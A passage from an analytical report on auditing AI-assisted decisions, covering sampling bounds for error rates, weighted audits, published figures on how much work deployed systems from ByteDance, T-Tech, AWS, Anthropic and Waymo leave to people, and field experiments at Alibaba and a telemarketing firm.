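Suppose, as before, that 99 of the 99,000 cleared claims are wrong, or 0.1 per cent. The office draws 300 cleared claims at random and has people work through them. Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, so the chance that all 300 are right and the audit finds no errors is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent.

A clean audit still rules out high error rates. At the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is the error rate at which a clean audit would happen only one time in twenty, which is close to 3/n for a sample of n claims. A clean audit of 300 claims is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 per cent, or 990 wrong claims, which is ten times the true number. The last column is based on the twelve minutes an expert needed to review a case from scratch in He and colleagues' study of TikTok Pay.

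| Claims audited | Chance of finding no errors if 0.1% are wrong | Highest error rate a clean audit leaves open | As a number of cleared claims | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 1% | 990 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | About 300 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 99 | 600 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% | About 30 | 2,000 |

At the same pace, reviewing the month's 1,000 escalated claims takes 200 hours, and auditing 3,000 cleared claims takes 600. The audit would typically find about three errors. Finding three would give an estimate of 99 errors among all the cleared claims, with a 95 per cent interval from about 20 to 290. To have a good chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent between two months, the office would have to audit roughly 20,000 cleared claims in each. It could instead run smaller audits and pool the results over a year, but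 it would then notice the change later.

The bound on the error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of claims it is drawn from. If the office grows until it clears 995,000 claims a month, an audit of 3,000 that finds no errors still bounds the rate at 0.1 per cent, but that bound now allows up to 995 wrong claims a month instead of 99.

Lawyers who use software to search large collections of documents face the same problem. They call the share of the unreviewed pile that is relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. That margin is too wide to be useful to the claims office, because 2 per cent of its cleared claims is 1,980. The margin assumes the worst case, in which half the pile is relevant. When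 errors are rare, the office should instead calculate the bound from the number of errors it finds.

A filter can also be right about nearly all the cases it rejects and still miss a large share of the cases it should catch. *TensorBound* (2026) studies bug reports from software that compiles and runs AI models. Its initial filter kept 780 reports, and people confirmed 264 of them as the kind of failure under study. Two reviewers then checked 600 of the excluded reports and agreed with 596 of the exclusions, or 99.3 per cent. The four misses imply about 45 among all the excluded reports, with an interval from 14 to 111. The filter may therefore have found anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent of the failures.

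### Auditing the risky claims more often

A uniform random sample works without assumptions about where the errors are. Every cleared claim has the same chance of selection, regardless of whether it is right or how confident the system was, so on average the share of errors in the sample equals the share among all cleared claims. The weakness is that reviewers spend nearly all their time on claims that were fine.

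The office can instead audit suspicious claims more often and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 9,000 of the cleared claims have a warning sign, such as a new repair firm, and 72 of the 99 errors are among them. The office audits 1,500 claims with the sign and 1,500 without it. It then weights each error it finds by the inverse of that claim's chance of being audited, a method called Horvitz–Thompson estimation.

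| Group | Cleared claims | Wrong | Chance of selection | Errors found, on average | Weight per error | Estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 9,000 | 72 | 1 in 6 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| No warning sign | 90,000 | 27 | 1 in 60 | 0.45 | 60 | 27 |

The weighted total of 99 is correct. Without the weights, the office would extrapolate from about 12.5 errors in 3,000 claims and conclude that about 410 cleared claims were wrong. The targeted audit finds four times as many errors as a uniform one of the same size, which gives the system more to learn from. Its estimate of the total is only a little more precise, typically off by about 44 claims instead of 56, because each mistake found in the large group adds 60 to the total.

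The method fails if any group has no chance of selection, because a claim can't be weighted by the inverse of zero. An office that reviews only escalated claims never selects cleared ones, so its records of 1,000 escalated claims would look the same whether 99 of the cleared claims were wrong or 9,900. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that groups with no chance of selection are common with selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to decide one way never appear in the labelled data. The office could still extrapolate from escalated claims just below the threshold to cleared ones just above it, but that assumes the score measures what it should, which is in doubt.

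The US Internal Revenue Service runs one set of audits to estimate unpaid tax and another to recover it, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The estimate comes only from audits of about 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year, which the agency examines almost line by line and also uses to train its main risk model. To recover tax, it audits returns that look likely to owe money. The random audits are expensive, and critics object that they burden honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues used past audits to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Picking the returns with the highest predicted yield raised a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Adding a little random selection removed much of the bias. Sampling returns with known probabilities proportional to risk, then weighting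 each by the inverse of its probability, removed the bias entirely and raised comparable sums, though the estimates varied more from year to year.

An audit's result also depends on the auditor's accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food assistance, assumes that a person who reviews a real error corrects it 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, a clean audit of 3,000 puts an upper bound of about 0.125 per cent on the error rate, instead of 0.1. False alarms matter more when errors are this rare. An auditor who wrongly faults one good claim in a thousand would double the office's estimate. Some errors, such as income from a job the applicant didn't mention, leave no trace in the file, so neither the simulated AI nor an auditor who reads only that file can find them.

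### Spot checks in recent systems

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the confidence threshold using audits. An expert reviews every decision below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, while each error found in a spot check raises it much more, because it stands for many others that nobody checked. If the target is to miss 10 per cent of the system's errors, and the expert checks 1 per cent of the decisions above the threshold, an error found above it moves it 890 times as far as one found below. Without the spot checks, every correction would lower the threshold, and it would keep dropping no matter how many errors the system was letting through.

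The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues holds however cases arise and however poor the confidence scores are. The gap between the target and the actual share of missed errors is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the size of each adjustment, γ is the chance of a spot check and n is the expected number of errors so far. With η and γ both at 0.01 and 200 errors a month, the bound is 100 percentage points after one month, which guarantees nothing, and about 8 points after a year. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and offer a different measure for that case. They also assume that the expert corrects every error in the cases reviewed. In the claims office, spot checks at 1 per cent would add 990 claims a month, nearly doubling the reviewers' work.

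Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that people review a sample of the cases a monitor did not flag, include groups where the monitor is likely to fail, and weight the results to match the real case mix. This is engineering advice, and Jarmak does not measure how many errors it catches. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of labels that an AI gave to LinkedIn records. Readers checked 350 records and found 62 misses and 8 false alarms. Misses accounted for an estimated 91 per cent of the resulting bias (90 per cent interval, 58 to 99 per cent), so the next round of checks went to unflagged records. After 300 more records, the interval was almost the same.

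Jiang and colleagues save money by using a separate AI model as the inspector. Every period, it ranks Keeta's conversations by how suspicious they look, then examines the most suspicious, some near the borderline, and some with low scores or of rare kinds. They include the last group because checking only the top-ranked conversations would reinforce the ranking's existing biases. They divide the number of bad conversations they confirm by the total number of conversations, including those nobody examined, so they describe the result as a lower bound on the true rate. The measured rate could fall because the service improved or because the inspector missed more bad conversations, and mistakes that both models classify as correct would not be counted.

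## What deployed systems report about the share of work left to people

ByteDance, T-Tech, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Waymo have all published figures about systems that leave some of their work to people. To show that learning shrinks the human share, a company would need to report its monthly escalation rate at a fixed threshold and say when it changed the underlying model. None of the five has done this. Most of their figures come from a single trial of about a week, and the only series that follows the human share of whole conversations covers four weeks. The figures show that software can take over a large part of routine support work, but not that the human share keeps shrinking because the software learns from people's answers.

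### What the companies counted

Vigil, ByteDance's support assistant, has handled the largest volume. In ten months it followed 131,433 sessions and posted 136,234 answers, or about one per session. But Vigil works only in conversations that an analyst has already joined, so its records can't show a fall in escalations. Liu and colleagues instead tracked the number of answers Vigil posted each day, which rose between 23 June and 22 July 2025. ByteDance had already extended Vigil to all sessions by then, so the rollout doesn't explain the rise. Busier days might explain some of it, since the figure is a count rather than a share. In that month, Vigil answered at least one question in 40.5 per cent of 22,594 sessions. It was handling more of the analysts' smaller questions, which may save them time without reducing the number of cases they work on.

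*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech, a technology company with a large customer-support operation. The system works inside the operators' software, where it opens procedures, fills in forms and writes to customers. T-Tech introduces it in three stages. The company first records what operators do for a week or more and trains a model to predict their next action. The model then proposes actions, which operators accept or correct, and a second model, the critic, learns from these responses to estimate whether an operator would accept a given action. In the last stage, the system carries out important actions alone if the critic's score is above a threshold. Otherwise it hands the session to an operator and resumes where the operator leaves off.

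In a seven-day trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, this system completed 45 per cent of sessions alone. Operators spent an average of 139 seconds on each customer, compared with 227 seconds in the group served only by people, and blind ratings showed no significant difference in quality. The 45 per cent is a single measurement, and it includes some sessions that may not have been resolved, because a session counts as automated if the customer doesn't reply within a time limit, and any later message starts a new one.

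A second T-Tech agent answers questions about bonuses for referring friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) broke 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer records that the agent could use. About three-quarters were fully supported. Staff used the rest to find gaps and improve the documents and tools. In training, the agent earned more reward for answers that covered the supported claims and for statements backed by evidence it had looked up.

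In an eight-day trial with about 35,000 conversations, the agent left 19.2 per cent to human operators, compared with 36.7 per cent for the company's older scripted bot. Fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours, which suggests that it wasn't simply ending conversations early. After the launch, Stoianov and colleagues followed the agent for four full weeks, from 21 September to 18 October 2026. The weekly human share was 15.6, 15.1, 12.2 and 14.2 per cent. They warn against treating the difference from the trial as an improvement, because customers may have been asking different questions. Four weeks are also too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation.

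The error figures are a reason for more caution. During the trial, experts found at least one mistake in 9.3 per cent of the agent's conversations they reviewed. After the launch, they found mistakes in 12.1 per cent of the 13,615 consultations reviewed. The two samples may not be comparable, and the trial's rate of critical errors was only 0.7 per cent. Still, the human share of the work and the quality of the automated answers may both have fallen. T-Tech could detect this only because it kept paying people to check the agent's work.

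Amazon Web Services has a longer weekly record, but that record doesn't include the share of work left to people. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers an AI assistant's work on 232 incidents over 17 weeks, during which eight engineers took turns on call. The assistant consults the team's runbook, a document that explains how to diagnose and fix known faults, and posts a first assessment of each incident. In the second half of the study, the assistant also compared its assessment with what the engineer eventually did and suggested changes to the runbook.

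Engineers remained responsible for every incident, and the work didn't clearly get faster. D'Antonio and Xie report that resolution times fell after the third week, but their weekly totals imply that the average automatic alarm stayed open for about 4.2 days in the first half and 4.7 days in the second. During the second half, the average rose from about one day in one week to almost nine days in the next. They acknowledge that many outside factors affect these times. The lessons go into a document that engineers also read, so the learning can help them handle incidents without reducing the number they handle.

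| System | What it learns from | Period and volume | Share of cases involving people | Followed over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil | Analysts' answers and shared documents | 10 months, 131,433 sessions | 100%, by design | Daily answers, for one month |
| T-Tech, operators' software | Operators' actions, acceptances and corrections | 7 days, about 15,500 customers per group | 55% of sessions | No |
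| T-Tech, referral bonuses | Checked claims from operators' replies | 8 days, about 35,000 conversations in two groups | 19.2% of conversations | Four weeks after launch, 12.2% to 15.6% |
| AWS runbook assistant | How engineers resolved incidents | 17 weeks, 232 incidents | 100%, by design | Weekly resolution times only |

### Learning, a better model or a changed setting

Some of these companies also ran tests that help separate learning from other causes. Liu and colleagues ran Vigil on 300 support sessions with parts of the system switched off. Using ByteDance's Seed-1.6 model, Vigil got 15.4 per cent of its answers right without stored knowledge and 40.9 per cent right with knowledge collected from earlier sessions. Adding a process that corrects or deletes bad entries raised this to 59.1 per cent. This is good evidence that analysts' answers improve the system, although the gain would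 have been smaller against a system that already had a well-kept manual.

A better model also made a large difference. GPT-5 got 38.9 per cent right with no stored knowledge, nearly as many as Seed-1.6 with its uncorrected store. If ByteDance had switched to a better model halfway through the year, Vigil's accuracy would have jumped for a reason unrelated to the analysts' work.

T-Tech's figures for the referral agent have the same problem. Before the main trial, the company compared several versions on live customers for nine days. The version it chose, an open model trained on operators' checked claims, closed 84.4 per cent of conversations on its own. A version that used GPT-5.5 without this training closed 85.2 per cent. T-Tech could therefore have made nearly all of its gain over the scripted bot by using a stronger model. It wanted its own model to control costs and avoid depending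 on an outside supplier.

The training seems to have done more for accuracy. Experts found critical errors in 0.9 per cent of the chosen version's conversations, compared with 3.1 per cent for a version trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers. Operators' replies had also helped staff to improve the documents the agent consulted, but Stoianov and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately. The 17.5-point gain over the old bot came from a better model, better documents, new tools and training together, so only part of it is due to what operators wrote.

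The most direct test of learning from human intervention comes from T-Tech's other system. Borovkov and colleagues trained a model on 170,000 logged actions and tested it on 2,500 cases in which operators had rejected an earlier suggestion. It chose the operator's action in 14.9 per cent of them. Adding 40,000 corrections, collected over one week, raised this to 25.7 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary actions stayed at about 71 per cent. The model still disagreed with the operator in about three of every four difficult cases. The algorithms in learning theory do much better because the expert's answer permanently resolves a case and often similar ones.

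The 25.7 per cent figure probably understates the system's competence. T-Tech's annotators examined a sample of 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2 per cent had been acceptable. An operator might have rejected one of these because they wanted a softer phrase or an optional extra check. Some of the disagreement is therefore a matter of taste, and more weeks of corrections might reduce the rest. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect the cases people handle this month to disappear from their queue next month.

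T-Tech also compared a version of its system in which an operator had to confirm the final step of every session with one in which the software could finish alone. Over seven days, with about 17,000 customers in each group, operators spent 188 seconds per customer with the confirmation and 150 without it. Letting the software finish alone saved this time without the software having to learn anything new. Loosening the threshold for the critic's approval would have a similar effect. T-Tech sets that threshold so that operators would accept a required share, for example 90 per cent, of the important actions the critic approves.

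### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user for permission before each action, but the user can switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

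Whether the human share fell or rose therefore depends on which kind of involvement one counts. In either case, the users did the learning. They decide how much to check, and experienced users apparently preferred to watch the work and step in when it went wrong. The comparison is less reliable because people who complete 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start and because, as Anthropic notes, some users may only have been adjusting the default to suit themselves.

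Anthropic reports one figure that fell over time, the number of human interventions per session among its own staff. It dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that a more capable system needs less help. It is weak evidence that the help made the system more capable, because the product was changing constantly and staff were gaining experience with it.

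Across all users, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also played a part. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday. A change in who was using the product could therefore hide a change in how much supervision it needed, or be mistaken for one.

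Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several plans, the agent would run without step-by-step approval unless the user chose otherwise. A plot of approvals per session across that date would show a sharp drop caused by the new default.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless cars ought to provide the best evidence, because they send requests for help to remote staff when they can't proceed or their software is uncertain how to, and the companies can record every request. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to say. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility wrote that its rate changes continually as its technology improves and that comparisons between companies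 could mislead. According to techyes (2026), Waymo told the senator that it keeps detailed records of these requests but considered the number per mile "not material".

Aurora learns from escalated cases by reviewing recordings of its remote sessions to improve the product. Only the company knows whether its trucks now send help requests less often.

Staffing levels give a rough upper limit on how much help people give Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. That comes to 1,680 hours of work a day. Waymo was providing tens of thousands of trips a day in California alone, so the assistants had an average of at most about five minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. The time they spent helping could be a few seconds per trip. Telling whether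 the work per trip was falling would require staffing figures and trip counts from several dates.

The most detailed account of requests covers one day, 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they may go. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above their usual level, the human assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though the dark lights didn't cause all of them.

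Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces these requests. Here, escalations led to fewer escalations of the same kind, although engineers made the change and the cars didn't learn it from the assistants' answers. Waymo gives no count of requests before and after the change. It also says that without an expert review of each stop, it can't be sure the car needed help, so a published rate would count unnecessary requests along with necessary ones.

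As Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep running into situations they are not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). New cities could keep the rate of requests for human help from falling below a certain level, as new kinds of claim do at the insurance office. The rate per mile might fall in a familiar city while rising across the fleet, and a company that reported only one average would hide both changes.

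### Which cases people still see

No study of these deployments compares the cases left to people with a random sample of all cases, or describes how the mix changed as the system improved. Borovkov and colleagues come closest, remarking that automation shifts operators towards complex cases that require judgment. They mention positive comments from operators but give no count of complex cases before and after. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) describe a document-checking system at the bank BMO that learns from reviewers' notes and from the decisions reviewers overrule. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of routine cases, unusual cases and cases where the system had invented something. This helps ensure that an update doesn't damage performance on the rarer kinds, but it doesn't show how often the bank's reviewers see each kind.

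The published figures give some indication that the work left to people is more varied than just the hardest cases. In T-Tech's referral trial, customers asked for an operator in 11.8 per cent of conversations with the old bot and 11.7 per cent with the new agent. If all of these customers reached one, they accounted for about 32 per cent of the operators' conversations under the old system and 61 per cent under the new one. The mix would then have shifted considerably towards customers who wanted to talk to a person, and their questions may have been quite ordinary.

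T-Tech's other system also leaves operators some easy work. It has too few examples of rare topics to train a reliable critic, so operators handle all requests on those topics, however simple. It also monitors each topic separately, and if customers' requests or the company's procedures change and quality drops, it stops working alone on that topic and goes back to making suggestions. Operators then review the whole range of requests on the topic until the system has enough new examples to retrain. During that time the company gets fresh answers on ordinary cases as well as doubtful ones, which is a useful exception to one-sided feedback.

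The type of work changes too. Operators accepted about 87 per cent of the system's suggested clicks and 92 per cent of its suggested transfers to a colleague, but only 51 per cent of its suggested messages to customers. A system that handles the steps people usually accept will leave them with relatively more writing and less routine navigation. Operators may then get plenty of practice at explaining decisions but much less at finding the right procedure, a skill they would need if the software stopped working.

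Some cases reach people because the software lacks access or information. About 7 per cent of the rejected suggestions at T-Tech involved something the system couldn't see or do, such as reading an attached image or making a phone call. When Claude Code stops to consult its user, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 21 per cent are to collect test results or other diagnostic information, and 12 per cent are to request passwords or access. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic's own model sorted the reasons. Supplying a password takes little expert judgment, and a model that had learned from many such replies would still need the user to supply the next password.

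Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. But in Anthropic's data on agents built by its business customers, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones, the reverse of what an escalation system should produce. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

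## Field experiments on workers who keep the harder cases

Company records can show how much work software has taken over, but not how the remaining staff would have done without it. Two field experiments can show this because they randomized which workers or customers dealt with the software. One was in customer service at Alibaba and the other in telephone sales. In both, software took on simpler work and people kept the rest. Some of those people then did better work, contrary to what the worry about reviewers would suggest.

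### A supervised agent on Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, from 15 to 31 August 2024. The company gave an AI agent to 302 customer-service workers chosen at random, while 345 others worked without it. All 647 were remote gig workers who answered customers by text, usually about three at a time. The researchers compared how the two groups changed, using 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

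The agent could take on a chat only if it concerned a standard problem, and fewer than one chat in ten qualified. A worker supervised each eligible chat and could watch it on a separate screen or take over at any time. Monitoring software also escalated a chat when the customer seemed frustrated or wanted something the agent couldn't do. The same worker handled all the ineligible chats from start to finish.

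Across all chats, the average duration fell by about 3 per cent, or about 15 seconds. Neither ratings nor repeat contacts, in which a customer comes back about the same problem within seven days, changed measurably. But eligible chats became about 15 per cent shorter, and their average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ineligible chats became about 2 per cent shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.09 points.

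Repeat contacts in eligible chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did.

### Taking over halfway through

A person took over nearly two-thirds of the eligible chats. Wang and colleagues matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker had handled throughout without the agent. They matched on factors including the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from the matched ones, with duration converted from their logarithmic scale. The last two columns describe what workers did after taking over.

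| How the chat went | Share of eligible chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating | Worker's messages | Worker showed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated for a technical reason | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change | 10.0 | 58% |
| Escalated because the customer was upset | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 | 8.9 | 44% |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.52 | 9.9 | 57% |
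| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 | – | – |

Workers coped well with technical escalations. These chats took about a fifth longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats that a person had handled from the start, and came back no more often. Evidently, a worker who joins a conversation late can still solve the problem.

After escalations involving upset customers, workers sent about a tenth fewer messages than after technical escalations. They also asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and showed less initiative, though they expressed as much empathy. A language model rated these qualities from the transcripts, and its ratings mostly matched those of two human readers on a sample of 500 chats. Wang and colleagues think the workers made less effort because it already seemed too late to win the customer back. They compare this to learned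 helplessness, in which people stop trying after finding that their efforts make no difference. The monitoring software usually escalated these chats late, after frustration had built up.

Part of the difference may arise simply because workers join long chats late, when the customer has already described the problem and there is less left to ask. Workers accounted for 43 per cent of all exchanges in these chats, compared with 65 per cent after technical escalations, but joining late would lower that share however hard they tried. Their replies took about 21 seconds on average, compared with 20, a difference that could be chance. The drop in initiative is harder to explain by timing alone.

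The matching also can't make the comparison fair. The software flagged these customers because they had become annoyed, and some would have become just as annoyed with a person, for instance on learning that they couldn't have a refund. Their matches were customers who began in a similar mood, many of whom presumably stayed calm. The 0.93-point gap in ratings therefore reflects differences between the customers as well as the agent's failure and the late takeover. The takeovers that workers began unprompted came earlier and went better, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that timing matters, but workers may also have picked chats they thought they could save.

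Most of the fall in ratings had little to do with the supervisors. About two-thirds of it came from chats the agent finished alone, when each change in the table is weighted by its share of chats. Customers came back no more often after those chats, so they may have disliked the agent's manner more than its answers.

The trial also gives some evidence about which cases reach people. Payment questions made up 73 per cent of the chats that the agent finished alone but only 41 per cent of technical escalations. After-sales problems made up 3 per cent of the agent's completed chats and 20 per cent of technical escalations. The technical escalations were closer to Taobao's work as a whole, where nearly half of all chats concerned after-sales problems and only about 7 per cent concerned payments. The eligible chats were a narrow group to begin with, so filtering out the easiest ones left a more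 varied mix in this trial.

### More attention for the other chats

The improvement in ineligible chats is the most encouraging result, because the agent took no part in them. According to activity logs, workers with the agent switched away from each ineligible chat slightly less often (0.15 fewer times on average) and spent six fewer seconds on other chats while it was open, out of a usual three and a half minutes. They were still responsible for as many chats at once, but the agent did some of the typing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the workers moved their attention to the chats that needed human judgment, which may explain the improvement.

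This finding deserves at least as much weight as the poor results with upset customers. It comes from comparing workers whom Alibaba had assigned at random, so it doesn't depend on matching one kind of chat with another. The gain was small, at 0.09 points in the daily analysis and 0.06 in the hourly one, but the agent also gave workers little help. Fewer than 10 per cent of chats were eligible, and the agent finished 35 per cent of those alone, so it relieved workers of at most 3.5 per cent of their chats entirely.

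Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats by number alone but for ineligible chats by both number and quality. Workers with attention to spare therefore had a financial reason to spend it on the ineligible chats. The pay rule can't explain why workers tried less hard with upset customers than with technical problems, because both kinds of escalation came from eligible chats.

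Because few chats were eligible, the trial also barely changed the workers' case mix. Takeovers made up only about 4 per cent of the chats they handled personally. If 60 per cent of Taobao's chats had been eligible, and the agent had needed help just as often, takeovers would have made up about half. Workers would then have spent much of the day joining conversations that had already gone wrong.

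Wang and colleagues consider having some workers do nothing but supervise the agent. They suggest that these specialists might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But the specialists might also lose touch with customers' ordinary problems, become less skilled and burn out from constantly dealing with frustrated people. Every worker in the trial kept a broad range of chats, and people still did most of the ordinary work, so the trial's good results provide no evidence about how such specialists would fare.

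### Sales calls without the refusals

*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a telemarketing company in which software took over much more of the routine work. The company sold credit cards by cold call. Half of the 40 agents in the experiment worked with a chatbot that made the first call and passed on only the customers who showed interest. Luo told Temple University (2025) that about 90 per cent of people who get such a call say they aren't interested. The other 20 agents dealt with these refusals themselves.

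The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to the two kinds of team. According to Temple University's summary of the same title (2025), agents who worked with the chatbot sold nearly twice as many cards. They were also 2.33 times as successful at answering questions outside the chatbot's training, which was the researchers' measure of creativity.

Random assignment came before the first call, so the teams with the chatbot didn't start with better prospects. The creativity measure is less reliable because it depends on which customers stay on the line long enough to ask a question, and a chatbot and a person may lose different customers. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of workers making fewer dull calls from the benefit of a machine that makes them without tiring.

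The more skilled agents gained most. An earlier draft, *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*, reports that creativity rose only when top agents dealt with difficult customers, and efficiency rose only when weaker agents dealt with easy ones. But the chatbot left the weaker agents with fewer easy customers. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report in their review *AI and jobs* that less skilled agents became slower because the remaining customers were harder to serve, while more skilled agents maintained or improved their speed.

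The 40 agents were divided by both skill and access to the chatbot, so each group probably had only about ten people. A few unusually good or bad salespeople could therefore have greatly changed the difference between skill levels. The finding that skilled agents benefit more is plausible, but the exact size of the difference isn't a reliable guide to other workplaces.

### What the sales agents said about it

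The researchers also interviewed 28 agents, with the company's cooperation. Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that agents without the chatbot spent most of their time trying to reach customers, being hung up on or having very short conversations. Those with it spent nearly all their time talking to customers who might buy. Agents at every skill level found the work harder and more intense with the chatbot.

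The more skilled agents described better moods and higher morale, and used the time they saved to develop new scripts. Most wanted the company to use the chatbot more. The less skilled agents had trouble persuading the more serious customers and described feeling nervous, demoralised and rejected. Many wanted the chatbot's role to stay as it was, because more automation would leave them with even harder calls. They asked for training and for the scripts that their more successful colleagues had written.

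Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that all groups performed better in their sales calls with the chatbot. Some agents were therefore under more strain while their results improved, and a manager who looked only at sales would not have noticed. The interviews covered a small sample of agents at one company, who knew that AI might eventually replace them, and this could have affected what they told the researchers. The interviews still suggest that average performance can rise while the job gets worse for the people who find the remaining work hardest.

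Whether workers benefit from keeping only the harder cases probably depends a great deal on what kind of routine work the software removes. A salesperson learns little about closing a sale from hundreds of people who hang up. Without those calls, the telemarketing agents got more practice at the hardest part of their job. A claims reviewer who no longer sees ordinary claims loses a more useful kind of practice. An office that expects the same benefit as the telemarketing company should first check whether its reviewers learn anything from routine cases.

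### Assistance that leaves the case mix alone

Software can also help with every case instead of taking some away. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

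This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the sales experiment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that dividing the work between software and people favours experts, whereas assisting people throughout favours novices. That would make sense, since an assistant helps novices with difficult cases, while software that takes the easier cases leaves them with more of the difficult ones and no help. But the explanation rests on two companies that also differed in their tasks and software, and nobody randomly assigned the two arrangements within one company.

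Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that support agents in the study who followed the AI's suggestions more often learned faster, and that this held even when the assistant was unavailable. Periods without the assistant show what people can do by themselves. Wang and colleagues didn't test Taobao's workers in this way, and 17 days would be a short time in which to detect a loss of ability anyway. On 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers, so it no longer had a group without the agent to compare them with over the following months.

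The sales experiment involved only about 79 customers per agent, and the researchers measured performance with the chatbot in place, not whether agents could still do the whole job without it. Neither experiment shows the software learning from the workers' answers during the trial, so neither tests the full learning loop. Most of the more skilled sales agents favoured adding their new scripts to the chatbot's knowledge. If the company did that and let the chatbot use the scripts, the chatbot could start taking over the conversations that had made the agents' job more interesting.

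## Laboratory and reader studies of judgment when the mix of cases changes

The field experiments changed the mix of cases, the software and the workload at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of the mix. In a laboratory, researchers can vary only the proportion of cases that contain a problem and check whether people judge the same borderline case differently.

Suppose the insurance office receives more fraudulent claims, so that the number of faulty claims among the month's 1,000 escalated ones rises from 100 to 300, while the number among the 99,000 cleared ones stays at 99. A reviewer who works through the escalated claims now sees a prevalence of 30 per cent, and one who audits the cleared claims still sees 0.1 per cent. Someone who read every claim, as staff would without the software, would see 0.4 per cent.

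### Ability and criterion

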